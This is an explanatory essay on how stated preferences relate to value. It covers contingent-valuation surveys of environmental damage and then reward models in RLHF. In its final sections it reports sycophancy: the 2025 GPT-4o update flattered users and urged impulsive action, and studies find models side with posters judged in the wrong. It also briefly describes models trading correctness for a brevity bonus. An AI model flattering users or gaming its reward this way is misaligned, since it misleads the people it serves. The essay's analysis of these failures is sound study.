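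Carson blames the wording of the questionnaires, which also told shoppers that the share of all the birds at risk was "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%". Many ecologists might have treated those three programs as equivalent. When the economist Michael Hanemann repeated the survey with 1 percent of the birds at risk for one group and 10 percent for another, the second group offered significantly more. Carson had also found 30 earlier comparisons in which people would pay more for a larger good. In two big face-to-face surveys, about pollution off Los Angeles and a conservation zone in Australia, people would pay almost twice as much for the larger good.

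These results show that surveys can detect differences in scope, but not that the amounts are right. In the Deepwater Horizon survey, support was higher for the larger set of injuries at every tax, and the lower bound rose from $136 to $153. The additional injuries, including harm to dolphins, corals and turtles, therefore added $17, or 12.5 percent, but nobody knows how much they should have added. Critics of an earlier survey by Chapman, Bishop and colleagues thought the difference it found was statistically significant but too small. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), they reply that the critics misinterpreted the survey, but this doesn't settle how large a difference would be enough.

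Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, favor a stricter test. (This is the economist Jerry Hausman, not the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who treats preferences as evidence of welfare.) The amount people would pay for two things together should equal what they would pay for one, plus what they would pay for the other after buying the first. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed. Carson answers that students fail the same test when they buy coffee and pizza. That is a good defense of surveys as a guide to behavior, but it doesn't support the measure view. If the amounts don't add up even for everyday purchases, the problem may lie in people's preferences as well as in the survey questions.

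The evidence since then is mixed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, and the result of their main analysis was ambiguous. Whitehead and colleagues reanalyzed 120 sets of votes from 51 studies. Only nine of their comparisons concerned scope, and four of those showed a significant difference at the 10 percent level when they used one common formula for the average. Across all 52 comparisons, which included tests of other predictions, 60 percent showed significant differences with the lower-bound formula and 35 to 38 percent did with three of the alternatives. Whitehead and colleagues warn against judging the method by these rates, because more suitable statistical models might find more significant differences in the same data.

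The review's other results matter more for magnitude. The average across the 120 data sets was 332 with the lower-bound formula and over 1,000 with two of the others. (The amounts are in a mixture of currencies, so only the comparison is meaningful.) Much of the gap comes from 21 problematic data sets, but without them the averages still range from 332 to 617, so changing the formula can nearly double the amount estimated from the same votes. Economists are also still looking for better ways to convey size. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, reports an experiment about the Amazon rainforest.

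### Paying for a coast and being paid to lose it

Researchers can ask people in a survey how much they would pay to protect a coast, or how much they would accept to let it be spoiled. The second amount is usually larger, sometimes much larger.

Part of the gap has nothing to do with surveys. Suppose that Rosa earns Y dollars, that every 1 percent rise in income does her the same amount of good, and that protecting the coast does her as much good as raising her income by a fraction r. The most she would pay, P, and the least she would accept, A, are:

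P = rY / (1 + r)

A = rY

If Rosa earns $40,000 and the coast is worth a 1 percent raise to her, she would pay up to $396 or accept $400. If it is worth as much as a doubling of her income, she would pay up to $20,000 or accept $40,000. Income can therefore explain a large gap between the two amounts when they are large relative to her income, but hardly any of the gap when they are around $50.

*Two explanations to the willingness to accept and willingness to pay gap* (Beja, 2012) describes further causes of the gap. If nothing Rosa could buy would replace the coast, even a large payment might not make up for losing it. She may also be attached to what she already has, so giving it up feels different from never getting it. Carson adds that a review of many studies found similar gaps in surveys and in real transactions, so the gap isn't just a product of hypothetical questions.

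Both amounts depend on more than the strength of Rosa's preference. In the example, the dollar figure changes with the question even though r stays the same. It also changes with income. Someone who earned $400,000 and cared about the coast exactly as much would pay $3,960. The measure view needs a common unit of welfare, which dollars don't provide.

Arrow and colleagues say that the right amount for damage already done is the compensation people would accept. Nearly all surveys ask what people would pay instead, because researchers expect unrealistically high answers to questions about compensation. Arrow and colleagues considered this the conservative choice, but it means that the usual figure doesn't measure the amount that is correct in theory.

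### Saying and paying

People often say they would pay more than they actually do, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. Carson cites a review of experiments that compared purely hypothetical offers with real payments. The median ratio was 1.35, or $135 offered for every $100 paid.

An experiment on two Montana rivers, which Arrow and colleagues describe, suggests that the excess can come from people who say they would give but wouldn't, rather than from overstated amounts. Researchers asked one group whether they would donate to keep enough water in the rivers for two rare species of fish, and gave another group the chance to donate on the spot. More people in the first group said yes, but among those who said yes, the amounts were much the same in both groups. The survey may still have been right about who favored protecting the rivers, since a person can want the fish to survive and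 still keep their money.

Carson thinks purely hypothetical experiments are a poor guide to surveys that might influence a government. If respondents believe their votes could affect a policy and that they would have to pay the tax, they have a reason to vote as they would in a real referendum. Poe and Vossler (2012), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, also argue that the important distinction is between answers with and without consequences, rather than the usual one between hypothetical and real answers.

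Some evidence supports Carson. In 616 comparisons from 83 studies, survey values averaged 0.89 times the values that economists inferred from behavior, such as how far people travel to a fishing site or how much more they pay for a house near a park. Economists can make these comparisons only because visiting a lake or buying a house leaves a record. Since passive-use value leaves no such record, the surveys are hardest to check where governments most need them.

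### Refusals that count as zero

Some people refuse to name a price for something they plainly value, or vote against paying anything for it. Economists call these responses protest zeros. Arrow and colleagues write that someone willing to pay the stated amount might still vote no because they think the tax falls on the wrong people, doubt the program would work, object to taxes in general, or think the oil industry should pay for its own damage.

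Three people might vote against the $15 tax for different reasons. Carl doesn't care about the Gulf, Dina thinks BP should pay, and Emil cares a great deal but expects the government to waste the money. The lower-bound formula assigns all three a value of zero.

In the Deepwater Horizon survey, 42.3 percent of those who heard about the larger set of injuries voted no at $15. The votes alone don't show how many of them were like Dina or Emil, but even a modest number would change the average substantially. If 10 percent of the whole sample would vote no at any price in protest, and these people value the Gulf as much, on average, as everyone else does, the average for the others would be 153 / 0.9, or $170. Reclassifying the protesters would therefore raise the average by $17, as much as all the additional injuries did.

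Researchers try to identify protesters by asking people to explain their votes. The panel recommended such questions but admitted that nobody knew how well they worked. People can also use their explanation as an excuse, such as blaming BP to avoid seeming indifferent to dying dolphins.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

The 1993 panel thought that surveys could be useful if they met demanding conditions. Researchers should draw a random sample, keep refusals to a minimum, test the questionnaire carefully and, if possible, interview people face to face. They should ask respondents to vote for or against paying a stated amount, because few people have had to put their own price on a public good, and respondents can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. Researchers should also tell respondents about the wider problem, including how common oil spills are and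 how much the country already spends on preventing them. For surveys meant for court, the panel also wanted a test of whether people asked about a larger good would pay more than a separate group asked about a smaller one. It concluded that good surveys were "reliable enough to be the starting point" for assessing damages.

Nearly 20 years later, Hausman (2012) found in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* that the main problems remained: hypothetical bias, insensitivity to scope, and the gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up. He thinks that respondents often have no stable preferences and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". Until researchers solve these problems, Hausman would give the surveys "zero weight in public decision-making" and leave the decisions to experts and the political process.

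Carson replies that ignoring the surveys can amount to giving a coast no value, which is unlikely to be right. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, dispute Hausman's reading of the evidence but say only that the debate is still open. Economists still use the results. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Drupp, Turk and colleagues, uses contingent valuation studies from around the world to estimate how the value of nature should rise relative to other goods.

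Hausman's objections are strongest against precise totals. A government deciding whether to spend $1 billion on preventing another Gulf spill could learn something from the $17.2 billion estimate even if it were several times too high. A court choosing between damages of $15 billion and $17 billion would learn much less, because the choice of formula or the treatment of protesters could easily account for the difference.

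### Size, sign and value

Insensitivity to scope is a bigger problem for using stated preferences to measure value than for using them to tell what people favor. A shopper who offers money to save 2,000 birds probably wants the birds to live. On the condition view, that desire is enough for the birds' survival to benefit the shopper, if it is the kind of thing that can benefit someone. The measure view also requires knowing how much more the shopper would gain from saving 200,000 birds, which the shoppers' answers don't reveal.

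Surveys may still reveal how people rank the programs if researchers ask differently. If both programs required the same tax, almost anyone who likes birds would presumably choose the one that saves 200,000. That ranking is enough for the Betterness Constraint, but it doesn't show how much each program is worth to them. Researchers also can't get reliable amounts just by asking each person about several numbers of birds. The panel rejected this approach because people might make their answers look consistent without making the amounts more realistic.

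A defender of the measure view could also accept the flat answers as accurate. If a shopper really cares no more about 200,000 birds than about 2,000, then saving the other 198,000 does that shopper no further good. This is less strange than it sounds, because it concerns only the shopper's welfare. If birds can be well or badly off, a welfarist has to count the benefit to the birds separately, and asking shoppers what they would pay doesn't measure that.

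Protest zeros are a problem for anyone who uses surveys to apply a preference condition, because unwillingness to pay can be mistaken for a lack of favor. Dina refuses to pay because she thinks BP owes the public a clean Gulf, so her refusal may come from caring about the Gulf more than most people do. She favors the Gulf, so the condition view doesn't imply that it is worthless to her. On the evidence view, her reason for refusing is evidence that the Gulf matters to her.

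These findings don't settle what value is. Flat answers might come from people who have definite preferences but report them badly, in which case the measure view could be true and the surveys poor instruments. They might also come from people whose preferences are only rough, in which case the view would yield only rough amounts. If Hausman is right that many respondents have no settled preference at all, then on this view what the survey asked about has no definite value, at least for them. People who accept all the survey results could still disagree about that conclusion. Some will find it absurd when the thing in question is an unspoiled coast, while others will think that a distant coast adds nothing to the life of someone who had never thought about it before the survey.

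## How a learned objective turns stated preferences into numbers

AI developers also ask people what they prefer, usually by showing them two responses to the same request and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model gives each response a score, and the developers then train the AI system to produce responses that score highly.

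Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and found that most use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they don't define. Whoever picks the training formula then also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether a preference counts as a condition of value, a measure of it or evidence of it.

### From comparisons to scores

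The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to train a reward model:

1. The developers collect requests, known as prompts, and have a language model write at least two responses to each.
2. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.
3. The developers take a language model and add a small final layer, so that it produces a single number for a prompt and response. This is the reward model, and its first scores mean nothing.
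4. They run the chosen response and the rejected one through the reward model, and adjust it to raise the first score relative to the second. They usually go through the data only once, because repetition makes the model fit the quirks of its examples.

To relate scores to choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

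The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50 percent. That chance rises to 73 percent if A scores 1 point higher and to 95 percent if A scores 3 points higher.

Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the reward model predicted a choice:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

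Suppose the chosen response scores only 0.5 more than the rejected one. The model gave that choice a 62 percent chance, and the loss is 0.47. Widening the gap to 2 raises the predicted chance to 88 percent and cuts the loss to 0.13. If another rater picks the other response, training narrows the gap again. With enough raters, the gap settles where the predicted share of votes matches the actual share:

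r_A − r_B = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B)

A dataset usually contains only one comparison of each pair of responses, so the reward model has to estimate these shares from similar pairs.

### Scores without a zero

Adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes none of the predictions, because it cancels out:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

A reward model that scores two responses at 3 and 1 fits the raters' choices exactly as well as one that scores both 10 points lower, at −7 and −9. The size of this shift can also differ between prompts, because raters never compare responses to different prompts. So a score of 3 doesn't show that a response is any good, or that it is better than a response scored 2 on another prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as "an absolute utility". Pruss likewise argues that preferences in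 general don't determine whether someone is in favor of anything.

The lack of a fixed zero does little harm to ordinary training. Adding 10 points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which responses training favors. One popular training method deliberately discards the zero. It generates a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) explains. If all eight responses in a group are useless, the best of them still ends up with a positive number.

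The zero does matter when the system could decline to answer, or when someone wants to apply a condition view. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, supply one by letting raters reject all the responses on offer. They fix the score of rejection at zero, so the score of any response becomes:

R = ln(share who choose the response / share who reject everything)

Suppose 60 percent of raters choose A, 10 percent choose B and 30 percent reject both. Measured against rejection, A scores ln(60/30), or 0.69, and B scores ln(10/30), or −1.10. An ordinary comparison, without the option to reject both, would have shown only that A is 1.79 above B.

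Rho and Lee tested the method by having a model write text with a particular sentiment. A common technique is to generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score. As N rose from 1 to 32, this technique kept an unacceptable response more than twice as often. Their own method, which generates small batches and can stop without an answer, reduced these failures by 70 percent. The HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had the same kind of data, since raters could mark both responses as invalid, but its creators used that label only to remove bad examples.

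Rho and Lee's zero marks the point at which a response is good enough for its prompt, which isn't quite the zero that the condition view needs. Raters expect more from an answer to a factual question than from a poem, and a rater could find a response slightly useful and still reject it. Asking whether the user would rather have the response than nothing comes closer, but users with different attitudes can give the same reply, as with Newbie and Diva.

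### How often people agree and how much is at stake

The gap between two scores depends on how consistently people choose, which may have little to do with how much the choice matters. Suppose 100 raters each compare two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, and 99 raters choose the other. In the second pair, one response gives better advice to a patient deciding on a dangerous operation, but the case is hard and only 60 raters choose it.

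| | Votes | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 99 to 1 | ln(99/1) = 4.60 |
| Advice on the operation | 60 to 40 | ln(60/40) = 0.41 |

The reward for fixing the spelling is 11 times the reward for giving the better advice. This affects training whenever improving one kind of response makes another kind worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) found that such trade-offs are common. It tracked 100 test examples while a model was trained on comparisons. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it started.

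The consistency of people's preferences tracks the size of the difference in value if their judgments contain the same amount of random error whatever they are comparing, because they then make fewer mistakes about large differences than about small ones. We can write this assumption as log-odds = β × Δ, where Δ is the real difference in value and β, which measures how reliably people notice differences, is the same for every comparison. But β clearly differs between some subjects, such as spelling and surgery.

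Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies what happens when β varies because raters have limited attention. A near-even vote may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to see. If β is 1 and the real difference Δ is 0.4, about 60 percent of raters choose the better response. If β is 0.05 and Δ is 8, the same share do. More votes won't separate the two cases, because the votes depend only on the product of β and Δ. When raters pay less attention, it also takes more votes to tell which response is better, and halving β quadruples the number needed.

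Measurements other than choices can help. In perception experiments that Xing analyzes, people's response times contained information about the size of the difference that their choices did not. The most sensitive people were about six times as responsive to a given difference as the least sensitive.

The more direct remedy is to ask how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always find the model people would most like. For example, suppose two developers are choosing between a model that is better at medical questions and one that is better at spelling. They agree about which response to each prompt is better, but the first cares more about medicine and the second about spelling. Because their comparisons are identical, any method that uses only comparisons will recommend the same model to both, and one developer will get the model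 less suited to their priorities.

Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a question from economics, asking five labelers what they would pay, from a fixed budget, to replace the worse of two responses with the better one. The labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs, and answering this way took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than simply choosing the better response. The amounts look sensible in individual cases. For a question about common data structures, a good answer was worth 6.34 more than a response that was only "#NAME?", while a somewhat more formal account of the nuclear family was worth only 0.13 more than a chatty one.

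In one experiment, labelers judged two models that differed on three prompts and also said which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favored the preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for training on choices alone. In a larger test with real training, both methods produced the preferred response about half the time. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by what labelers would pay, the method that used amounts did better, 56.7 percent to 52.8 percent. It did worse on style, 55.6 percent to 66.7 percent, as one would expect from a method that gives style less weight.

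These results show that the amounts carry information about importance, but they have the same problems as surveys about oil spills. Nobody paid anything, so the labelers may have overstated what they would pay. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that each extra dollar is worth the same, and divide each labeler's amounts by how much those amounts vary. This puts everyone on one scale by assuming they all care equally overall, much as scoring Lena's and Omar's favorite holidays at 10 did. The amounts still measure improvements, so they provide a unit but no zero point.

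### When raters differ

A single reward model usually combines the choices of many people, without any record of who made which choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the data, such as a rater's income, mood, or the instructions they were following.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that, when preferences depend on hidden context, scores learned from unlimited comparisons of randomly selected pairs rank responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. In the paper's version, a response's count is the average share of votes it wins against each of the others. Suppose A beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 52 to 48, and B beats C by 60 to 40. A's count is 51.5 percent, B's is 54.5 percent and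 C's is 44 percent. B gets the highest score, even though most raters prefer A to B.

The rule also doesn't account for how much people have at stake. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80 of 100 users are too well off to qualify and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, while it is worth 50 to each of the other 20. Including it adds an average of 9.2 units of value per user. But 80 percent vote against it, so the reward model scores including it 1.39 below leaving it out. If the information were worth only 2 to each of the 20, including it would do harm on average, but the votes would be the same. This is why Siththaranjan and colleagues can prove that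 no method can always recover average value from comparisons.

The learned ranking matches the average if people's hidden differences spread the value of every option in the same way. That condition fails here because opinions about the grant differ much more than opinions about most other content. Giving extreme preferences less weight may not be bad, since a few people with very strong likes and dislikes could otherwise control the system. But under the measure view, the 20 students' strong preferences count in full, and a Borda count doesn't measure how strong they are.

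Voters can also manipulate a Borda count, so a rater who understood the system could gain by lying. In the example with A, B and C, supporters of A could say they preferred C to B, which would lower B's count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of scores for each response instead of a single one, so that a wide range reveals a hidden disagreement. They tested this on data from raters, some told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. When they used one version of their method and judged each response by the bottom of its range, the figure was 13 percent.

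### The measure view as a weighted sum

To follow the measure view, a developer would reward a system only for how strongly people favor what it does. There is no single reading of that strength, so the developer would probably combine several, such as what a user says they would pay, how they rate a response and how quickly they choose it:

R = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Each a is one signal of how strong a preference is, and each w converts that signal into a common unit. For several users, the developer would add up their totals, which also requires a weight for each person.

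When signals are added together, a high value of one can make up for a low value of another. This is harmless if every signal measures the same thing, but it is a problem if one measures something the others can't replace. Li and colleagues studied this problem in a different setting, where developers wanted correct answers that were also short. Adding a bonus for brevity led models to shorten their answers quickly and get more of them wrong, whatever the bonus's weight.

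Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and brevity adds up to 0.5. A model that reasons at length about a hard problem has a 20 percent chance of solving it but gets a brevity bonus of only 0.05, so its expected reward is 0.2 + 0.05, or 0.25. A one-word guess that is certain to be wrong earns 0.5. If the developers multiply correctness by brevity instead, the guess earns nothing, and reasoning at length has the higher expected reward.

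A similar problem arises when a developer adds a quality score g to the user's preference a, weighted by w, so that R = g + w × a. If the friendship from the earlier examples has g = 8, the user dislikes it at a = −2, and w = 1, then R = 6. The system would keep promoting the friendship, although it has no value on the condition view.

### The condition view as a gate or a constraint

The simplest way to code the condition view is as a gate that passes on the quality score if the user favors the thing and blocks it otherwise. A gate needs a zero point, which ordinary comparisons don't provide. Its output also jumps at the threshold, which is a problem for both training and philosophy. When Li and colleagues penalized length only in responses whose quality score was above a threshold, every threshold they tried gave worse results than ordinary training. The penalty applied just above the threshold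 but not just below it, so making a response slightly better could lower its reward. Multiplying instead of using a threshold avoided the jump and matched ordinary training on quality.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training with reinforcement learning, replaces a weighted sum with a smooth gate. A system earns f for the correctness of its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and extra points for good habits such as citing evidence:

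reward = f + f × σ(f) × extra points

The gate, f × σ(f), is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for a half-correct one and 0.73 for a perfect one. The system therefore can't earn the extra points by citing evidence for a wrong answer.

One could use the same gate for preferences, setting R = a × σ(a) × g. If g is 100, a faint liking of 0.1 gives a reward of about 5 instead of 100, because any condition without a jump must act partly as a measure. But attitudes, unlike correctness, can be negative. A mild dislike of −1 gives a reward of −27, while loathing at −10 gives almost exactly 0. Like the earlier condition formulas, this one would need a separate rule for negative attitudes.

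The other option is a constraint. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a reward model on raters' judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on their separate judgments of harmfulness. The raters also labeled each response as safe or harmful. The researchers trained the cost model to give safe responses negative costs and harmful ones positive costs, so the labels supply the zero point that comparisons lack.

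They then trained a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit. Solving such problems directly is hard, so they used a standard technique that turns the constraint into a penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a compact version, with r for helpfulness, c for cost and d for the limit:

L = average of [r − λ × (c − d)]

Training raises L while adjusting λ, which can't be negative. If the average cost is above the limit, λ goes up and the penalty gets heavier. If the cost is below the limit, λ falls toward zero and training focuses on helpfulness.

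To apply this to the condition view, let r be the quality score g, let the cost be −a, and set the limit at zero. The expression becomes the average of g + λ × a. With λ fixed, this is a weighted sum, so the condition view differs from a weighted sum only in how λ changes. Once users favor what the system does for them, λ can drop to zero, and making them favor it more then adds nothing to the expression, as the condition view requires. As long as they don't favor it, λ keeps rising until their preferences outweigh quality.

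Dai and colleagues compared their method, which uses an adjustable weight, with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or safety at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable one. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to their test prompts fell from 53 percent to 2.5 percent.

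However, this constraint applies only to the average. If nine users favor something at 1 and a tenth dislikes it at −5, the average is 0.4 and the constraint is satisfied. The condition view applies to each person, so it implies that the thing does the tenth user no good. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe but settled for the average because the stricter version is hard to train.

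Later methods tighten the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF can't guarantee that the finished model stays within the limit, and presents a method that guarantees this with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, an existing method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which comes closer to what the condition view requires. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes.

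A gate also magnifies the error from misreading a preference. Dai and colleagues' final cost model correctly classified responses as safe or harmful 86 percent of the time. If an assistant were equally good at telling a weak liking (a = 1) from indifference, its average error would be 0.14 on the measure view, but on the condition view it would be 1.1 for the friendship and 14 for the violin playing. Mistaking indifference for a weak liking produces just as large an error, because the gate then gives full credit for something the user doesn't care about.

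The condition view has an easier task in one respect. The same cost model was right only 70 percent of the time about which of two responses was more harmful. As with the shoppers and the birds, it was easier to tell which side of a line something was on than how far it was from the line. But the raters had 14 defined categories of harm to help them, and nobody has a similar list for what counts as favoring a friendship.

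### The evidence view as Bayesian updating

On the evidence view, the assistant starts with an estimate of how good something is for the user, and revises it when the user says something. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the thing is good / chance of the statement if it is not)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If users would refuse good help as often as bad help, the ratio is 1 and a refusal is no evidence about whether the help is good for them.

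The probability that a person prefers one option to another has to come from a model of how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common one, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to β times its expected utility. When β is 0, people choose at random, and as β grows, the probability that they choose the best option approaches 1. Researchers apply the model to what people say they prefer as well as to what they do. With two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model with β added to represent how reliably people choose the better one.

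Take the user who refuses help with keeping up a friendship, and suppose the help would be worth either 2 or −2 to them. Because of the illness and the bad months, the assistant initially puts the probability that it would be worth 2 at 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1. In the Boltzmann model, the refusal divides these odds by e^(2β).

| Reliability of the refusal (β) | Odds divided by | New chance that help is good | Expected value of helping |
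|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 35% | −0.6 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 7% | −1.7 |

Depending on β, the assumed reliability of the user's stated preference, the same five words could leave the assistant thinking that help would be good for them or nearly sure that it would not. β should be low if the user is ashamed of having neglected the friend, and very high if the question is which font they like. On this view, a preference against help never rules out that help would be good, but a reliable one can make it very unlikely.

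Asking again doesn't necessarily help. If an assistant with β = 0.5 treats three refusals as independent, it divides the odds by 2.7 three times and concludes that help has only a 17 percent chance of being good. But if shame caused all three, the second and third add almost no information, and the correct estimate is still close to 60 percent. The same problem arises with Maya and her Spanish class, where a mistaken idea of well-being would bias every choice in the same direction.

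The assistant also needs a value for β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's errors aren't just random noise, because people respond to how a question is framed and fear losses more than they value gains. They cite a result that behavior alone can't rule out the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to get what they least want. In the example, β would then be negative, and a refusal would make help look better. To rule out that hypothesis, the assistant needs some independent knowledge of what is good for people, such as the platitudes about friendship that Hausman recommends or later reports from users who did get help.

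Someone who holds the condition view could also use Bayesian updating to estimate the chance that the user favors the friendship, then multiply that chance by g. The views differ over what the assistant is estimating. On the condition view, the bad months matter only if they reveal something about the user's attitude, whereas on the evidence view they can show directly that the friendship is good for the user, whatever the user feels about it.

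### Assistance games

Some researchers treat learning what people value as a cooperative game between a person and a machine. Xing mentions this approach, which others call an assistance game. Both players do better when the outcome is better by the person's standard, but only the person knows that standard. The machine has to infer it from what the person says and does, so it treats each statement as evidence of that standard.

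The machine can also decide whether to ask. Before the user says anything, helping with the friendship has an expected value of 1.2 and doing nothing has a value of 0. If answers have a reliability of 2, an assistant that asks first, and helps only if the user agrees, can expect 1.56, so asking is worth 0.36. At a reliability of 1 it is worth 0.16. At 0.5 it is worth nothing, because even after a refusal the expected value of helping is 0.4, and the assistant would go ahead anyway. An assistant that maximizes expected value therefore asks only when the answer could change what it does. (The calculation leaves out any harm in overriding a refusal, which would count in favor of respecting the answer.)

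The person in an assistance game has no reason to lie, unlike a rater whose vote feeds into a Borda count, because the machine's objective is to do what is best by that person's own standard. They also have a reason to be more informative than they otherwise would be. A user who knows the assistant is learning might say "I'm too embarrassed to write to her" instead of just refusing, which would tell the assistant both what they want and how to interpret the refusal.

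In the usual version of the game, the hidden standard is what the person really prefers. A statement is then evidence of a preference, and the preference still measures value. The game fits the evidence view only if the hidden standard is how good things are for the person, which the person may also be unsure of. The machine could then learn something about the friendship that the user doesn't know.

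### Ratings and missing ratings

Many chatbots let users click a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down under a response. Unlike a comparison, this rates a single response as positive or negative. Whitfill and Slocum note that one training method, KTO, learns from such binary ratings. A developer could score a response by ln(thumbs up / thumbs down), which is zero when the two are equally common. But a thumbs-up, like a vote, doesn't show how much the user valued the response, since someone might give the same rating to a corrected comma and to advice that saved their marriage.

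Most users don't rate responses, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 1,000 users read a response that is good for 800 of them and bad for 200. If 2 percent of the first group click thumbs-up and 10 percent of the second click thumbs-down, the response gets 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Its score, the natural log of thumbs up divided by thumbs down, is −0.22. If everyone had rated it, the score would have been 1.39.

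The difference is ln(2/10), or −1.61, and depends only on how often each group responds. Rho and Lee derive the same kind of error for developers who rebalance their data so that raters seem to reject responses more or less often than they do. The error shifts the zero point but doesn't affect comparisons between two responses with the same response rates. In this example, the shift would cause a gate to block something that most users favor.

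Treating silence as a rating of zero is another mistake, like counting protest votes as a lack of interest in the Gulf. In a weighted sum, it makes a response that 16 people liked and 984 ignored look almost worthless. Leaving out the silent users assumes that they are like those who clicked, which is false here. On the evidence view, silence also counts as evidence. Users who found the response good stay silent 98 percent of the time and the others 90 percent, so silence multiplies the odds that a user found the response good by 98/90, raising the chance from 80 to 81 percent. A developer needs the response rates to calculate this, and can estimate them only by asking some of the people who didn't click.

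## How much weight AI systems should give to what users say they want

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but not why. The reply may have solved their problem, or they may have enjoyed hearing that they were right. The difference matters when a developer trains a system on these ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

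Developers usually train a chatbot on several reward signals, and the weight they give each one shapes how the chatbot behaves. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it rates replies on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and on whether users like them. Its April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

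The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement and flattery sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

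OpenAI thinks that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job in a fit of anger. A candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the candid reply wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If it has half the weight, the flattering reply wins by 7 to 6. The flattering reply wins whenever the main signal's weight is below 62.5 percent.

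OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Users' approval also played a part in the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. None of the tests specifically tracked sycophancy, and if people tend to approve of flattery, a trial that measures approval won't detect it.

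OpenAI later wrote that user feedback is critical but that the company is responsible for interpreting it correctly. This fits the evidence view, whereas OpenAI had treated ratings as a measure when it added them to the reward. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is still an attitude of the user's, so the plan changes which attitude counts and leaves open whether it should serve as a measure or as evidence.

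### Flattering advice about real conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common flattery from AI is, then tested how it affects the people who receive it. Across 11 leading models, AI replies affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human replies did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time.

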